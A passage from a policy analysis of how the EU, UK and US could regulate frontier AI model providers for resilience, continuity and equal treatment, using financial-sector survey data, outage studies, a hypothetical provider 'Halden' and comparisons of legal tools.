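The AI Act has its own test for general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has the necessary capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). The European Commission can also use the criteria in Annex XIII to designate a model trained with fewer operations if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

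Five of the seven criteria describe the model: its number of parameters, the quality or size of its training data, the computing power used to train it, the kinds of input and output it handles, and its performance and autonomy. The other two describe its reach. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market if its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union. The number of registered end users also counts, but the annex sets no figure for it.

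Among the four tests, the 10,000 figure is the only numerical threshold for reach that a legislature wrote with AI models in mind, so other lawmakers may want to borrow it. It is a weak measure of dependence because a bakery that opened an account and never used it counts the same as a payment company that sends the model every transaction. The threshold also depends on whether the model is available to business users, so a provider with 10,000 registered accounts could reach it on the day it releases a new model, before anyone depends on that model.

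The purpose of the test explains the choice. The Act addresses harm that capable models might cause, for example by helping with cyberattacks, and a widely available model could cause more of it. The resulting duties are to test models, reduce those risks, report incidents and keep the models secure. They do not oblige a provider to serve anyone or to keep a model running.

### The United States: vital systems and catastrophic effects

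The United States counts a system as critical infrastructure if its loss would have a debilitating impact on any one of security, economic security, public health or safety. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, coordinates work across sixteen critical infrastructure sectors. Hosted AI models fit most naturally in information technology, where membership carries few obligations.

A stricter test applies to individual systems. A 2013 executive order required the Department of Homeland Security, of which CISA is now part, to identify infrastructure where a cyber incident could reasonably cause "catastrophic regional or national effects" on public health or safety, economic security or national security. The order excluded commercial information technology products and consumer information technology services. A chatbot subscription is clearly excluded. API access to a model is harder to classify,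 because it is a service sold to businesses and the exclusion for services covers only consumer ones. The test is also limited to cyber incidents, so it would not cover a provider's decision to retire a model, however much damage that did.

None of the four tests covers unequal treatment, so a legislature that wants to impose a duty of non-discrimination on AI providers cannot use any of them to decide when that duty applies.

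### What British financial firms reported

The best evidence of how far one sector depends on outside AI comes from the fourth AI survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published on 26 October. Firms took part voluntarily and had until 31 July to reply, according to Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026). DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded and 105 of them completed the full version, which included detailed questions about AI agents.

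| Finding | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI systems that came from third parties | 33% | 39% |
| Highly material AI systems that came from third parties | 35% | 53% |
| Share of the three largest cloud and computing providers | 73% | 79% |

The most striking change is in the third row, where outside suppliers' share of the AI systems that firms considered most important rose from about a third to more than half in two years. The regulators cautioned that the respondents and the scope of the survey had changed, so part of the rise may reflect who answered. But that alone is unlikely to explain an increase of 18 percentage points, particularly when the suppliers' share of all systems rose by only six.

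The figure does not mean that 53 percent of important systems depend on OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, because a third party can be a small company selling a fraud-detection program that it trained itself. Firms also rated the importance of their own systems, so two banks might rate the same tool differently.

The 79 percent figure covers cloud and computing, a market where the Treasury had already designated four large suppliers. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) provides the nearest comparison for models. In it, the three largest providers accounted for 44 percent of the model providers that firms named. This suggests that firms spread their business more widely among model developers than among cloud companies. But a bank that uses three developers may run all three models on one cloud.

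Firms know little about what they are buying. Only 24 percent said they understood their third-party systems in depth, and 81 percent relied mainly on assurances from the supplier, according to 凤凰网财经's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the *Financial Times*. The consortium that advises the regulators had raised the same problem in February, noting in its minutes that firms had limited visibility of how models are designed, when suppliers update them, and how their performance changes. A bank with such limited visibility would have trouble spotting the slow kind of contagion.

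The survey is fairly reassuring about how much work would stop if the models failed. Among the firms that completed the full version, 80 percent used AI agents to support people's decisions, and only 2 percent had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9 percent expected to let agents execute trades, start payments or approve customer outcomes within a year. If a model that advises staff goes down, they can usually carry on more slowly. But 46 percent of these firms had agents that act by themselves within fixed rules, as DIGIT also reports, and an outage would interrupt those immediately.

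The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) said that developments in frontier AI were deepening the connections between financial firms through "common technologies and providers". UK Finance, the banks' trade body, points to the risk that a provider might shut down a shared service as a precaution, which telephone and card networks rarely did. A developer that discovers a dangerous flaw in its model could have good reason to switch it off even while it is working normally for customers.

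The survey and the European registers cover only finance, so a legislature can't use them to work out how many hospitals, courts or software companies would be in difficulty if a particular provider failed. Anyone who wants a trigger that covers the whole economy will have to collect that information first, perhaps by asking providers for a breakdown of their largest customers by sector.

### What users did when a model disappeared

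Changing providers looks easy to a programmer. Many providers accept requests in the format OpenAI made popular, and routing services let a customer choose among hundreds of models through a single connection. A company whose software uses that format or a routing service can redirect its requests in minutes.

Two models can respond differently to the same instructions, so a bank that has spent months checking one model has to check its replacement too. *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025*, a survey of business users by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, found that 37 percent of companies used five or more models, up from 29 percent a year earlier. It also found that switching became harder once a company built agents, because a long chain of steps tuned to one model can break when another replaces it. In the June minutes, members of the British consortium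 also linked hosted software services to greater reliance on the supplier.

*2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update*, by another venture capital firm, Menlo Ventures, found that only 11 percent of companies had actually changed provider over the previous year, while 66 percent had moved to a newer model from the same provider and 23 percent had changed nothing. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, but it had no obvious reason to understate switching, since Anthropic was gaining customers. The switching rate is far higher than among British cloud customers, less than 1 percent of whom switch each year. However, it does not show how many of the other companies wanted to leave their provider and couldn't.

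Outages give better evidence of short-term substitution, because they remove a model without warning. *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2024) compared share trading during ChatGPT outages with trading at other times. Trading volume fell during the outages, especially for companies with fresh news. This suggests that investors did not fully replace ChatGPT by switching to another chatbot or by reading the news themselves at the same speed. The study covered a period when ChatGPT had fewer serious rivals, so the effect might be smaller today.

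A longer interruption began in Italy at the end of March 2023, when the country's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. Kreitmeir and Raschky studied more than 8,000 programmers in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). The output of those in Italy fell by around half over the first two working days and then recovered. Italians' use of tools for getting around internet blocks rose at the same time, so many of the programmers had probably regained access to ChatGPT rather than found a working replacement. Those tools would not help if the provider itself were down.

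*An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services for Large Language Models* (2025), by Chu, Talluri and colleagues, uses incident reports from OpenAI and Anthropic. ChatGPT failed less often than Claude, but its failures took longer to fix. OpenAI was better at keeping a fault in one service from affecting the others. For a company that uses both a provider's chatbot and its API, that isolation can matter more than the total number of failures.

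It is still uncertain whether one provider's failure can bring down another. On 4 June 2024, ChatGPT, Claude and the search service Perplexity all had problems within hours of one another. Some observers suggested that people locked out of ChatGPT had overloaded the other two, though nobody proved it. The outages of 3 September 2026 followed a similar pattern, again with no proven link. Overload would be an especially awkward cause for a regulator, because customers could all have tested fallbacks and still find them unavailable when everyone switched at once.

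### Is the model market a natural monopoly?

A natural monopoly exists when one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more could. Electricity lines are the usual example, since a second set of cables down every street would be wasteful. If frontier models are also a natural monopoly, competition will not protect customers for long, and there is a much stronger case for lasting duties of equal treatment, perhaps even price control.

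The argument starts from two costs: a large payment *F* to develop a model before anyone can use it, and a small cost *c* to answer each question. One firm that answers *Q* questions spends *F* + *cQ*. Two firms that develop equally good models and share the same questions spend 2*F* + *cQ*, so society pays for development twice. This waste is proportionally larger when development makes up more of the total cost. If development costs $1 billion and answering costs $4 billion, having two firms raises the total from $5 billion to $6 billion, or by 20 percent. If answering costs only $250 million, it raises the total by 80 percent.

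Tejas Narechania, one of the two legal scholars who make the case for acting early, set out an earlier version of this argument in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022). He added that a system with more users collects more data, which helps it improve and attract more users. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), Vipra and Korinek argued that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly. They recommended using competition policy to keep that market open to challengers, and regulating the leading models for qualities such as reliability and interoperability. Researchers at the American policy institute RAND examined the conditions one by one in *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market* (2024). High development costs and low copying costs favour a single seller, but differences between products can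 leave room for several.

The market has not behaved like an electricity grid so far. In *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, Menlo Ventures estimated each developer's share of what businesses spend on access to language models.

| Developer | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% | 27% |
| Anthropic | 12% | 40% |
| Google | 7% | 21% |

Menlo has a stake in Anthropic, so its figures call for caution, but they would have to be very wrong for OpenAI to have kept its 2023 lead. The market was still concentrated in 2025. American merger authorities add up the squares of firms' percentage shares and call a market highly concentrated when the total exceeds 1,800. The three largest firms' shares alone give 2,770. When three sellers hold 88 percent of a market, a customer who is refused service may have few good alternatives, even though no seller has a monopoly.

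Prices have also fallen fast. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that matching the performance of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, cost $20 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process) in November 2022 and seven cents in October 2024. This is good evidence that firms can't keep their prices high, but it isn't conclusive, because it tracks the price of a fixed level of performance. A customer who always needs the newest model doesn't benefit when GPT-3.5's level of performance gets cheaper.

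Open-weight models also limit the leaders' power. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2025 that the best of them trailed the frontier by about three months on average. A provider that tried to exploit its customers would lose those who could manage with a slightly less capable model. Some would have to rent or buy a lot of hardware to run the model themselves, but they could instead pay a cloud company to run it, and several may compete to offer the same model.

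Supporters of the natural monopoly view can reply that this is serial monopoly, in which each generation of models has one winner that can charge what it likes until the next winner replaces it. A yearly change of leader would then not protect a software company that the current leader had shut out, because the company could lose its customers to a rival within a year.

That reply is right about the time scale, since competition that works over three years doesn't help a firm that will run out of money in six months. But serial monopoly requires a period in which one seller has no competitors, and the spending figures show businesses dividing their money among three sellers. The reply works better for narrow tasks in which one model is clearly ahead for a while. For those tasks, a regulator could look for customers who tried the second-best model and found it inadequate.

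On present evidence, natural monopoly is too uncertain a basis for permanent control of prices or entry. The high concentration does support a narrower duty of equal treatment, especially where a provider sells a model to companies that compete with its own products. The dispute over natural monopoly has little bearing on resilience, because a bank that cannot switch providers within four hours has the same problem however many providers there are.

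### One provider, four answers

A hypothetical company shows how much the tests differ. Suppose Halden develops a frontier model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations and has 14,000 registered business users in the EU.

Suppose the EU has 5,000 banks and 600 of them use Halden's model for a critical or important function. Those 600 hold 45 percent of EU bank assets, and two of them are global systemically important institutions. A systemic clearing house also uses the model. Of the 600 banks, 450 could move to another provider within a day. The other 150, including both global banks, would need nine months to test a replacement.

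In Britain, 60 financial firms use the model. Four large banks rely on it to screen payments for fraud and would have to hold payments back after four hours without it. Each would need three weeks to switch providers. In the United States, Halden sells to hospitals and manufacturers, whose staff would keep working during an outage, but more slowly.

Under DORA, Halden meets most of the first step's criteria. Its 600 customer banks are 12 percent of the total and account for well over 10 percent of assets, and they include both kinds of systemic bank. But it fails the replacement test, because only 150 banks, or 3 percent of the total, would struggle to replace it, and the threshold is 500. Halden is therefore not designated, and officials never get to use their judgement, even though two of the world's most important banks would need nine months to leave.

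The British Treasury could probably designate the provider. An outage of about three hours, like Claude's on 3 September, would end an hour before the four banks had to hold payments. An outage of about fifteen hours, like Amazon's in October 2025, would force all four to hold payments on the same day. A minister could reasonably conclude that this threatened confidence in the financial system.

The AI Act covers Halden's model because of the computing power used to train it. The number of business users would matter only if that computing power had fallen below the Act's threshold, and would then be one factor in the Commission's decision. In the United States, Halden would belong to a critical sector, as thousands of other technology companies do, but an outage that slows hospitals is unlikely to count as catastrophic.

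| Test | Deciding fact | Result for Halden |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | 3% of banks are stuck; the threshold is 10% | Not designated |
| UK section 312L | Four large banks would hold payments after four hours | Probably designated |
| EU AI Act | Training passed 10²⁵ operations | Covered, for safety risks |
| US critical infrastructure | Harm serious but not catastrophic | In a sector, but not singled out |

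The EU and the UK reach different results partly because they measure different things. DORA counts the firms that could not switch providers, and it would probably treat the 450 banks that need a day to switch as able to do so. But if those banks, like the British ones, can go only four hours without service, they could not switch in time during an outage. If the test counted every bank that could not switch in time, it would include all 600, or 12 percent of EU banks, which is enough to meet the threshold.

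Small changes would also reverse some of the answers. If 350 more European banks built agents that took months to move, Halden would meet DORA's threshold. If the four British banks kept a second model ready and tested it regularly, the Treasury would have much less reason to act. Neither change would affect Halden's position under the AI Act.

Halden's figures support different duties for different customers. The British banks need a more reliable service or a faster fallback. The 150 European banks also need at least nine months' warning before Halden withdraws the model, but none of the four tests would identify that need. A trigger written for AI could identify it if large customers reported, for each important function, how long they can do without the model and how long they would take to replace it. If replacement takes longer than they can wait, the provider is a candidate for resilience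 duties. If it also takes longer than the provider's notice period, there is a case for adding a continuity duty.

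## Choosing a legal tool for frontier model providers

The legal tools differ in who can use them, whether they need new legislation, which duties they can impose, and how easily a later government can undo them. For example, the British Treasury could use existing powers to put a company like the hypothetical Halden under resilience rules, but an American software company that Halden refused to serve would probably need Congress to pass a new law.

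### Britain: designating a model developer

In September 2025 the House of Commons Treasury Committee wrote to ask AI providers how designation as a critical third party would affect them. Radmore's *AI providers respond to Treasury Committee* reports that the largest providers expected the Treasury to designate them and supported the regime, but warned against duplicating existing oversight. Some smaller providers, and some that did not focus on financial customers, expected to stay outside the regime.

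The committee's January 2026 report called for such designations by the end of the year and accused the authorities of taking a "wait and see" approach. The Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority all rejected the accusation in replies that the committee published in April (Wiles, 2026, *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism*). The Treasury said it was gathering evidence and expected to make its first decisions during 2026. Regulation Tomorrow's summary of that reply, in *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026), includes no commitment to name an AI developer. The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, told Computer Weekly that the Treasury's "apparent inertia" perplexed her.

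In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026), writing as deputy governor of the Bank, said that an AI provider could be designated if a failure of its services would threaten financial stability. She added that financial firms did not yet seem to use generative AI or AI agents in a way that created systemic risk, but that this could change rapidly.

Neither the Treasury's July round of designations nor its November one included a standalone model developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, although Google and Microsoft, both named in July, also develop models. Hillier welcomed the July decision and said there "may come a time" to consider specific AI firms, according to HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime* (2026). The Treasury expects to designate only a small number of companies in total.

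The evidence for designating a developer is stronger now than when Breeden wrote. In the October survey, outside suppliers provided more than half of the AI systems that financial firms considered most important. The survey probably came too late for the November round, because designation is slow. Linklaters' *UK lays out six month process to choose critical third parties* says the company has three months to respond to a proposal, and the Treasury then has up to three more to decide. If the Treasury had opened a case on the day the survey came out, it might not have finished until late April 2027.

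### Models that banks reach through a cloud company

A bank can buy access to many models from Amazon, Google or Microsoft instead of from the developer. The Treasury has designated all three, but it is unclear whether the detailed rules cover the models they host. According to Linklaters, the Treasury tells each designated company which of its services are "material", and the detailed rules apply only to those services. HSF Kramer's account of the July round does not mention hosted models.

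The answer also depends on who sells the model. Designation applies to one legal entity, so a model sold by another company in the same group could fall outside the regime. If the designated company is the seller, it at least has to be open with regulators about the model. If the Treasury also treats the hosted model as a material service, the company has to test it, plan for its failure, and map the suppliers behind it, including the developer.

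Even then, the developer itself would have no duties. That matters less for outages than for withdrawals, because a model running on Amazon's servers can keep working when the developer's own API fails. If the developer retires the model, Amazon can pass on the notice it receives but may have no right to keep offering the model. A bank that buys directly from the developer lacks even this partial protection, which is the best argument for designating developers.

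### The European Union

European financial supervisors signalled on 2 December 2026 that DORA could apply to specialist AI companies, according to PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026). The supervisors would not need new legislation, but a developer would still have to meet the thresholds that Halden did not.

For now, financial supervisors are addressing frontier AI through the firms they already regulate. The European Supervisory Authorities' *ESA statement on frontier AI models* (2026), published on 31 July, places no new legal obligations on AI providers, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Frontier AI and DORA* (2026). The statement encourages financial firms to keep an up-to-date inventory of their technology, including AI components and APIs, to fix security flaws faster, and to prepare for several systems failing together. DORA already requires these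 firms' supplier contracts to cover incident reporting, business continuity, audits and exit. Goodwin therefore expects AI developers to face the same detailed questions that cloud companies have faced.

EIOPA's *ESA Statement on frontier AI models* (2026), a summary from the insurance authority, is mostly about attackers using AI tools to find weaknesses quickly and exploit those in shared infrastructure. DORA offers more to a bank that fears losing access to a model. For critical or important functions, a contract must include a transition period during which the provider keeps the service running while the bank moves elsewhere. A global bank can probably negotiate the nine months it needs, but a small savings bank may have to accept whatever the provider offers.

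The AI Act gives the European Commission much stronger powers over providers of general-purpose models, and the Commission has been able to use them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require the provider to reduce a serious systemic risk. It can also restrict the model's availability or have the provider withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

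The Act does not require developers to keep a model running. Developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents, but the Act counts a disruption of critical infrastructure only if it is "serious and irreversible", so an outage that ends after three hours would rarely qualify. Forcing a developer to withdraw a model could even cause the harm that continuity duties aim to prevent. If the Commission made Halden withdraw its model over a dangerous flaw, 150 European banks would lose a service they need nine months to replace.

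The Digital Markets Act comes closer to a duty of non-discrimination, but it doesn't fit AI models well. Its list of covered services includes search engines, virtual assistants and cloud computing, but not AI models. The Commission might be able to regulate a model that is part of one of those services, but it would need new legislation to cover models in their own right. The Act's duty to offer business customers fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory access applies only to app stores, search engines and social networks.

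Britain's competition authority has more discretion because it can give a company strategic market status in any digital activity. It could therefore write conduct rules for a model developer under existing law. It would first have to assess at least the next five years and find that the company's market power was substantial and entrenched. That would be hard to show for any single developer, because the market leader changed between 2023 and 2025.

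The most promising European law for dealing with outages may be NIS2, the EU's second network security directive. It requires cloud computing providers and many other companies to manage security risks, plan for business continuity, and give the authorities a first warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. The directive defines cloud computing as broad remote access to a scalable pool of shared computing resources, which arguably covers a hosted model. If national authorities agree, these duties apply to the developer's whole service, including what it sells to hospitals, and no one has to designate the developer first.

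Network security law can also deprive customers of a service. In August 2026 the British government proposed amendments to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let ministers order companies in sectors such as health, energy and water to stop using a supplier. *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026) reported that ministers could issue such an order without naming the supplier publicly or sending it a copy. A hospital that depended on that supplier's model might have to remove it even if the developer was willing to keep providing it.

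### The United States: a seventeenth critical sector

In August 2026 the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation published *The Invisible Backbone*, which proposed that the president designate AI as the seventeenth critical infrastructure sector. The president could do this with a memorandum. The proposal covers models, the data centres and chips they run on, and the platforms that deliver them.

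ARI applies a four-part test from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. The sector must be coherent, its disruption must be debilitating, existing rules must leave its risks poorly managed, and the coordination that comes with designation must help. In 2024 the White House declined to designate two other candidates, space systems and the bioeconomy. Officials said that space was already part of many sectors and that the bioeconomy's risks were not distinctive enough. ARI argues that no agency has comparable authority over AI's risks, and that AI faces threats other sectors do not, such as poisoned training data and the theft of a model's trained parameters.

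The reply is convincing about the threats but less so about coherence, because AI, like space, is spread across other sectors, and the information technology sector already includes data centres.

Designation would bring AI companies under the 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents. The sector would also get a lead agency, a place in the national risk plan, intelligence about threats, and a list of its most important companies. ARI also wants enforceable security standards, but asks Congress for those separately. Designation alone would not require a developer to keep spare capacity, accept a customer, or give notice before retiring a model. The reporting duty is also narrow. The 2022 law covers incidents in which someone interferes with a computer system "without lawful authority", so an ordinary software fault would probably not count.

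Designating AI as critical infrastructure would mostly benefit the developers. Companies in a critical sector can get incident response, security software and threat intelligence from the government, often free, according to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*. That could make attacks less damaging, which would help customers only indirectly.

Two former officials who spoke to CyberScoop expect frontier models or their developers to come under critical infrastructure policy eventually, but have doubts about the method. Matt Hayden, who worked on infrastructure risk at the Department of Homeland Security, predicts that agencies will fight over which one leads. He also points to ANCHOR-CI, a programme the department launched in July, which lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors. Bob Kolasky, who ran CISA's National Risk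 Management Center, says some of the sixteen sectors already work much better than others. Adding OpenAI and Anthropic to the information technology sector would provide much of the same help as creating a new sector.

### The United States: bank examiners, an executive order and a bill

An older American law, the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, does bind suppliers. It lets bank regulators examine work that a supplier does for a bank as if the bank were doing it. The Act covers bookkeeping, computation, statistical work and similar functions, which plausibly include screening payments for fraud with a model. Under a related rule from 2022, a supplier must tell its bank customers as soon as possible about an incident likely to disrupt its service for four hours or more. Claude's outage on 3 September lasted about three hours, which is below that threshold.

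Regulators can already use this power to examine a developer's operations, but it covers only services to banks and does not require the developer to serve a bank or keep a model available. The federal regulator of credit unions has no equivalent power over suppliers.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 addresses how hackers could use new models. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) explains that developers may give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. An earlier draft reportedly set 90 days. The National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, but participation is voluntary, and the order explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing. In September, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*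 (2026) reported that the administration had declined to publish its AI security framework. Outsiders therefore cannot check what the administration asks of developers under the framework.

The administration has also acted without any framework. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) says that in June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and that the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. The administration lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. Customers could therefore lose access to a model and regain it with no published rule explaining why, or whether it might happen again.

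Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act, a bill introduced in July, would require developers to give the NSA access to their most capable models at least 21 days before release. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) notes that developers would not need the agency's approval or have to fix the problems it found. A developer that withheld access would face a fine of at least $100,000 a day. At that minimum, a year of fines would total $36.5 million, which a leading developer could easily pay. The law firm considers the bill unlikely to pass in its current form before this Congress ends, after which it would have to be reintroduced.

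Some states have gone further than the federal government. California and New York require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, and Illinois will require them to hire independent auditors. Like Warner's bill, these laws strengthen product safety rules. They don't require a developer to keep serving the people who depend on it.

### Comparing the tools

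| Tool | Who can use it | New law needed? | Duties it can impose | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK critical third party regime | Treasury | No | Resilience and orderly exit, for financial customers | Treasury removes the designation |
| DORA designation | European financial authorities | No | Oversight of resilience, through recommendations | Authorities revise the list |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | No | Safety, security and incident reports | Commission can reassess a designated model; changing the duties takes legislation |
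| NIS2 | National authorities | Probably not, for hosted models | Resilience and incident reports | EU legislation |
| Digital markets laws | European Commission; UK competition authority | EU: yes, to cover models as such; UK: no | Some non-discrimination and easier switching | EU reviews at least every three years; UK status lasts five years |
| US critical sector | President | No | Cyber incident reports | A later president can reverse it |
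| Bank Service Company Act | US bank regulators | No | Examination and notice of outages to banks | Regulators can examine less; repeal takes Congress |
| June 2026 executive order | President | No | None that bind developers | Any president can revoke it |
| New statute | Congress, Parliament or the EU | Yes | Any of the three | Another statute |

Most of the tools that need no new law deal with resilience. Only the digital markets laws deal with unequal treatment, and only the financial rules cover withdrawal in much detail. An American agency cannot easily fill those gaps by reinterpreting an old statute, because under *Loper Bright* judges decide what the statute means.

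An authority should be able to drop a developer from a list when the developer's customers leave, which may happen quickly in this market. A notice rule should be harder to reverse, because a bank planning a nine-month migration needs the rule to last that long. Legislators can do both by writing the duty into a statute and letting an authority decide which companies it covers.

### The case for larger changes

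Sitaraman would go beyond these tools and have legislators apply public utility law to AI one layer at a time. He stresses that this law never had a single blueprint, and that some of it aimed to speed up an industry, because companies invest more when they can rely on a key input at a fair price. His paper with Narechania lists tools such as equal treatment, compatibility between services, and separation, which stops a company from running businesses that compete with its own customers.

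The case for regulating AI as infrastructure is strongest for cloud computing. Ramzanali's *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology* compares the three big cloud companies to the railways that once carried 90 percent of coal and whose prices states and Congress regulated. A cloud company that sells its own models, or owns part of a developer, has reason to favour them when computing power is scarce. Requiring cloud companies to treat all developers equally would protect the others, and might keep the model market competitive enough that model providers would not need a similar duty. It would also face fewer free speech objections than an equal-access rule for models. The main risk is in separating cloud businesses from model businesses, which would be very hard to reverse if integrated companies turned out to build better systems. Legislators could begin by requiring cloud companies to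 disclose the terms of their partnerships with developers.

Ramzanali and Lenhart propose a new federal agency. They argue that Congress has built up "regulatory debt" by relying on laws written for other industries, and that rules for a few frontier developers would miss the problems in data, cloud computing, search and app stores. The June episode supports them, since the government had to use export controls for lack of a more suitable tool. An agency with authority across the economy could also find out how many hospitals and software companies depend on each developer, which no financial regulator can do. But a new agency takes years to build, and even an expert agency can reverse itself, as the FCC did when it reclassified broadband as its majority changed. To prevent such reversals, Congress would have to write the main duties itself and leave the agency to apply them.

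Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, prefers an industry body modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American securities brokers regulate themselves. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea. Its main attraction is that the companies' engineers have the expertise to write technical standards and could revise them as models change, far faster than Congress could. Ramzanali and Lenhart object that FINRA works only because it enforces federal securities law under the supervision of a government agency. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea, so a purely voluntary body might start without one of the largest developers.

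An industry body would be better suited to setting technical standards than to ensuring equal treatment. All developers benefit from a common way to report outages or test backups, since one company's failure may send many users to the others. They don't share the same interest in equal treatment, because members would be judging complaints about their own refusals to provide access. Members could also write standards that only large companies can afford to meet. A legislature could leave technical standards to the body and assign complaints about access to a public authority.

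Governments could also provide AI themselves. Harvard's Ash Center uses "public AI" to mean publicly owned and operated computing, data and models, together with utility-style regulation of private companies. Customers refused by private developers could use a public model instead, and no official would have to decide whether the refusal was fair. The government would also decide when to retire the model. In *Public Options*, Sitaraman notes that the possible designs involve trade-offs in state capacity, dependence on companies, competition, national security and equity.

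A government could avoid the cost of training a frontier model by hosting an open-weight one, as Yuksel's hospital does, though customers who needed the best model would still depend on private developers. In an outage, the public model would have to take on all of the failed provider's customers at once, as Fedwire must when CHIPS fails, and this would require a great deal of idle computing power. A public model would therefore help more when a provider refuses service or plans to withdraw it than when the provider fails suddenly.

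The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) argues for regulatory restraint until someone demonstrates a market failure. Because nobody knows how AI will develop and a rule written now may be hard to undo, ICLE sees value in letting regulators learn first. In the meantime, existing laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety still apply. ICLE's model is the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004, which postponed most passenger safety rules for private spacecraft unless a serious incident occurred. Operators still needed licences and had to tell passengers about the risks, and the industry grew while regulators gathered experience.

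ICLE's case for waiting is a strong argument against controlling AI prices or deciding who may enter the market, because prices have fallen quickly and the leading developer has changed. But restraint can become permanent. Congress first set the ban on spacecraft rules to end in 2012 and has extended it several times, most recently to 2028. Waiting can also do harm, as Korea's legislators found when the Kakao fire followed their failed bill on data centres. And regulators learn from waiting only if someone collects the information, so the same reasoning supports requiring providers to report outages and how much their largest customers depend on their services.

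### A sequence for choosing

A legislature or regulator can work through the following steps in order, skipping any that address a problem it has not found. Each step uses the narrowest tool likely to solve the problem.

1. Find out who depends on the provider and for what. Financial regulators can use their registers and surveys. For the rest of the economy, a short statute requiring large providers to report their outages and most dependent customers would be enough.
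2. Check whether customers can protect themselves. If a bank could keep a second model ready or negotiate a longer notice period, its own regulator should press it to do so before anyone regulates the developer.
3. If customers in one regulated industry can't protect themselves, oversee the developer as a supplier to that industry. In finance, this means designation in Britain or under DORA, and examination under the Bank Service Company Act in the United States.
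4. If an outage would do serious harm in several industries, apply a general resilience law. In the EU, authorities should first test whether NIS2 covers hosted models. Congress would have to write a new duty, because designating a critical sector would not create one.
5. If the provider refuses customers or favours some over others, start with competition and digital markets law. A new duty of equal treatment makes sense if those laws cannot reach the provider and the customers have no comparable alternative.
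6. If withdrawals come too fast and contracts do not solve the problem, legislate for a minimum notice period. This needs no control over prices or over whom the provider serves.
7. Consider price control, separation or a public provider only if competition has failed for several years and equal treatment would not be enough. Separation is the hardest of the three to reverse.

For Halden's four British banks, the regulators should first ask whether a tested second model could take over within four hours. If not, the Treasury should designate Halden. The two global banks among the 150 in Europe can probably get nine months' notice by contract, so a statutory notice period would mainly help the smaller banks. A software company that Halden refused to supply would have to show that no other provider's model could do the job, which many would find difficult because the market has three large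 sellers.

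## Writing a resilience duty for AI models

If the Treasury designated Halden, the company would have to set a maximum tolerable level of disruption for the model that four British banks use to screen payments. Disruption to a card network is easy to recognise because payments stop going through. But Halden's model could answer every request within a second and still fail by approving payments that it would have held a week earlier. A resilience duty for AI therefore has to define what counts as a working model before it can limit failures.

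### What "working" means

A model can fail for a particular use in five ways: the customer can't reach it, the customer can't get enough answers quickly enough, the answers are less reliable than when the customer tested the model, someone has stolen the model, or someone has tampered with it.

| Failure | What the customer notices | Does an uptime rule catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of service | Requests fail, or nobody can log in | Yes |
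| Slow or rationed service | Answers come late, or the provider limits requests | Yes, if late and refused requests count as downtime |
| Changed behaviour | Answers come on time but differ from those the customer tested | No |
| Security compromise | Possibly nothing | Only if the attack stops the service |
| Shared error | Often nothing, until someone compares many customers' results | No |

*AI Assurance* (2026) gives the example of a travel assistant instructed to recommend non-stop flights first. After an unannounced update to the model, the assistant sometimes ignores this instruction. Software that monitors only errors and delays does not detect the problem.

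Even an outage can be hard to define. On 21 July 2026, people could not log in to ChatGPT for about 22 minutes and later for another ten, but OpenAI (2026) noted that users already signed in could continue and that the API kept returning answers. In November, Anthropic (2026) reported that a fault at Microsoft had disrupted Claude's connection to customers' mail and calendars for about 25 hours. An assistant that sorted incoming mail was useless during that time, even when the model was running. An uptime rule should therefore measure whether customers can complete their whole task, including logging in and using any connected tools.

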